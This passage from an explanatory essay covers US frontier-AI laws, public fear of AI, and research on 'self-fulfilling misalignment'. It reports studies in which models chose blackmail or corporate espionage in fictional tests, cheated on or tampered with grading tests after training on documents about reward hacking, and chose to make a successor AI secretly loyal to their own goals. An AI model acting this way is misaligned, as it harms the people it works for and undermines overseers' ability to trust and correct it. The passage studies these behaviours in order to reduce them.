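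This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming stories make the public forget about bias. It doesn't settle whether such stories distract governments, because a legislative committee with time for one bill must choose among dangers, while a survey respondent can rate them all highly. Researchers could test this by comparing the hearings, staff and money devoted to each kind of harm before and after existential risk became prominent. More spending on existential risk would be a distraction only if it took resources away from harms such as bias.

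### Fear and the laws of 2026

The main state laws on the most powerful AI systems are older than the autumn 2026 polls in which many Americans said they feared an AI disaster. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

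The alarm of that autumn therefore can't have caused these laws. Earlier public concern may have contributed, as may experts, campaigners and legislators' own worries, but their effects are hard to separate. The laws are also much weaker than what many people tell pollsters they want. They require companies to be open about risks, whereas most Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for such a ban in September 2026, but it had not become law by early December.

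Popular support may not be enough to make a bill law. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, after polls commissioned by its supporters found that most voters approved of it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Some researchers have tried to make the danger more vivid to politicians. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into fictional situations in which they could not reach their goals by honest means. Fortune (2025) reported that some of them chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage, and that Anthropic stressed it had designed the tests to force such a choice. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers. The exercise became famous, but that is weak evidence that it changed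 anyone's vote. In the experiments with Corion, making AI seem more harmful did not increase support for bans.

### Can stories about rebellious AI make AI rebellious?

The blackmail tests also raised the question of why a model would behave like a film villain. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict a vast quantity of text, including novels and news reports about murderous computers, and researchers' warnings. Post-training then makes the model helpful and discourages harmful behaviour. A model may learn from the pretraining text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way when told that it is one. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment", misalignment being behaviour that goes against what people intended.

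In January 2025 *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, had reported signs of such an effect with a less dramatic kind of misbehaviour. The researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed habit of cheating to get a high score but contained no examples for a model to copy. In the largest model the rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents describing an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. One of the smaller models did not cheat more. Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded a model's code, but weaker ones sometimes remained.

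*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which compared four models. One learned from ordinary web text, and one from a version with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in the "article" questions but not those in the "textbook" questions, so the "textbook" questions test whether the models applied a lesson to new cases. The table gives the share of harmful choices before post-training.

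| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seemed to lead the models to make worse choices. But the filter removed friendly and neutral discussion of AI along with the hostile kind, so the experiment can't show that stories about AI revolt were responsible. Adding documents about bad AI had only a modest effect, and none on the textbook questions. Adding good examples had a far larger effect than either adding bad ones or removing discussion of AI.

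After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model that had seen extra documents about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

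These models were far smaller than the leading ones. They chose between two written answers and did not carry out actions. The researchers could not afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results varied by chance.

OpenAI repeated the experiment on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, 2026). The documents still shifted answers to the multiple-choice questions in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on bad and good examples scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as a model that had seen neither. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. Further training in reasoning mattered more than the documents. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it used less than a tenth as much invented text as Tice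 and colleagues.

Anthropic is more confident that stories about AI affect how AI behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude had blackmailed people in the company's tests. They concluded that its safety training, which consisted mostly of chats, had not prepared it to act as an agent, so in unfamiliar situations it relied on what it had learned in pretraining. They thought it had "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that safety training had taught it to associate good behaviour with the character of Claude.

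They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with new stories about admirable AI. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, so the model had not simply memorised the right answer.

This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail people. In one of Tice and colleagues' experiments, classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, helped much less than short documents about AI facing specific dilemmas. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they described the AI's reasons for behaving well, but the two teams also used different models and tests.

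Anthropic was less cautious in public. Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, quotes its statement that the source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Vermes objects that Anthropic is blaming the internet for behaviour the company exists to prevent. Anthropic itself says better safety training would have prevented much of the behaviour, so it is still responsible even if the explanation is right.

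If further experiments confirm the effect, public fear of AI could slightly increase the danger people fear. That would still be a poor reason to stop warning people, because developers choose their training data and can add better examples. Researchers could isolate the effect of frightening stories by removing them from the training data, keeping other writing about AI, and comparing how models trained with and without them act when given real tasks and tools.

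### What might help

People who worry about misplaced trust or fear often recommend AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge to use AI sensibly and judge its output. Since February 2025, European Union law has required companies that supply or use AI to promote such knowledge among their staff. Training could plausibly help, but a course that only made people suspicious would not improve their judgement, because they would reject right answers along with wrong ones. Researchers could test a course fairly by randomly assigning people to take it or not, then counting how many right and wrong AI answers each group accepted.

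AI literacy won't necessarily remove fear, since an accurate account of the 2026 break-ins might well make readers more worried. Someone who learns that chatbots don't secretly hate people could still worry about what AI agents can do with a company's passwords.

Another proposed remedy is to describe AI more clearly. Experiments provide little evidence that replacing words such as "thinks" helps, but more evidence that telling people how uncertain a particular answer is can help. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study accepted some wrong answers even when told about the uncertainty.

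Changing how people use a system can also reduce over-reliance on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before following an AI's advice, for example by having them choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations to the advice did, and they worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company competing for users may be reluctant to adopt them.
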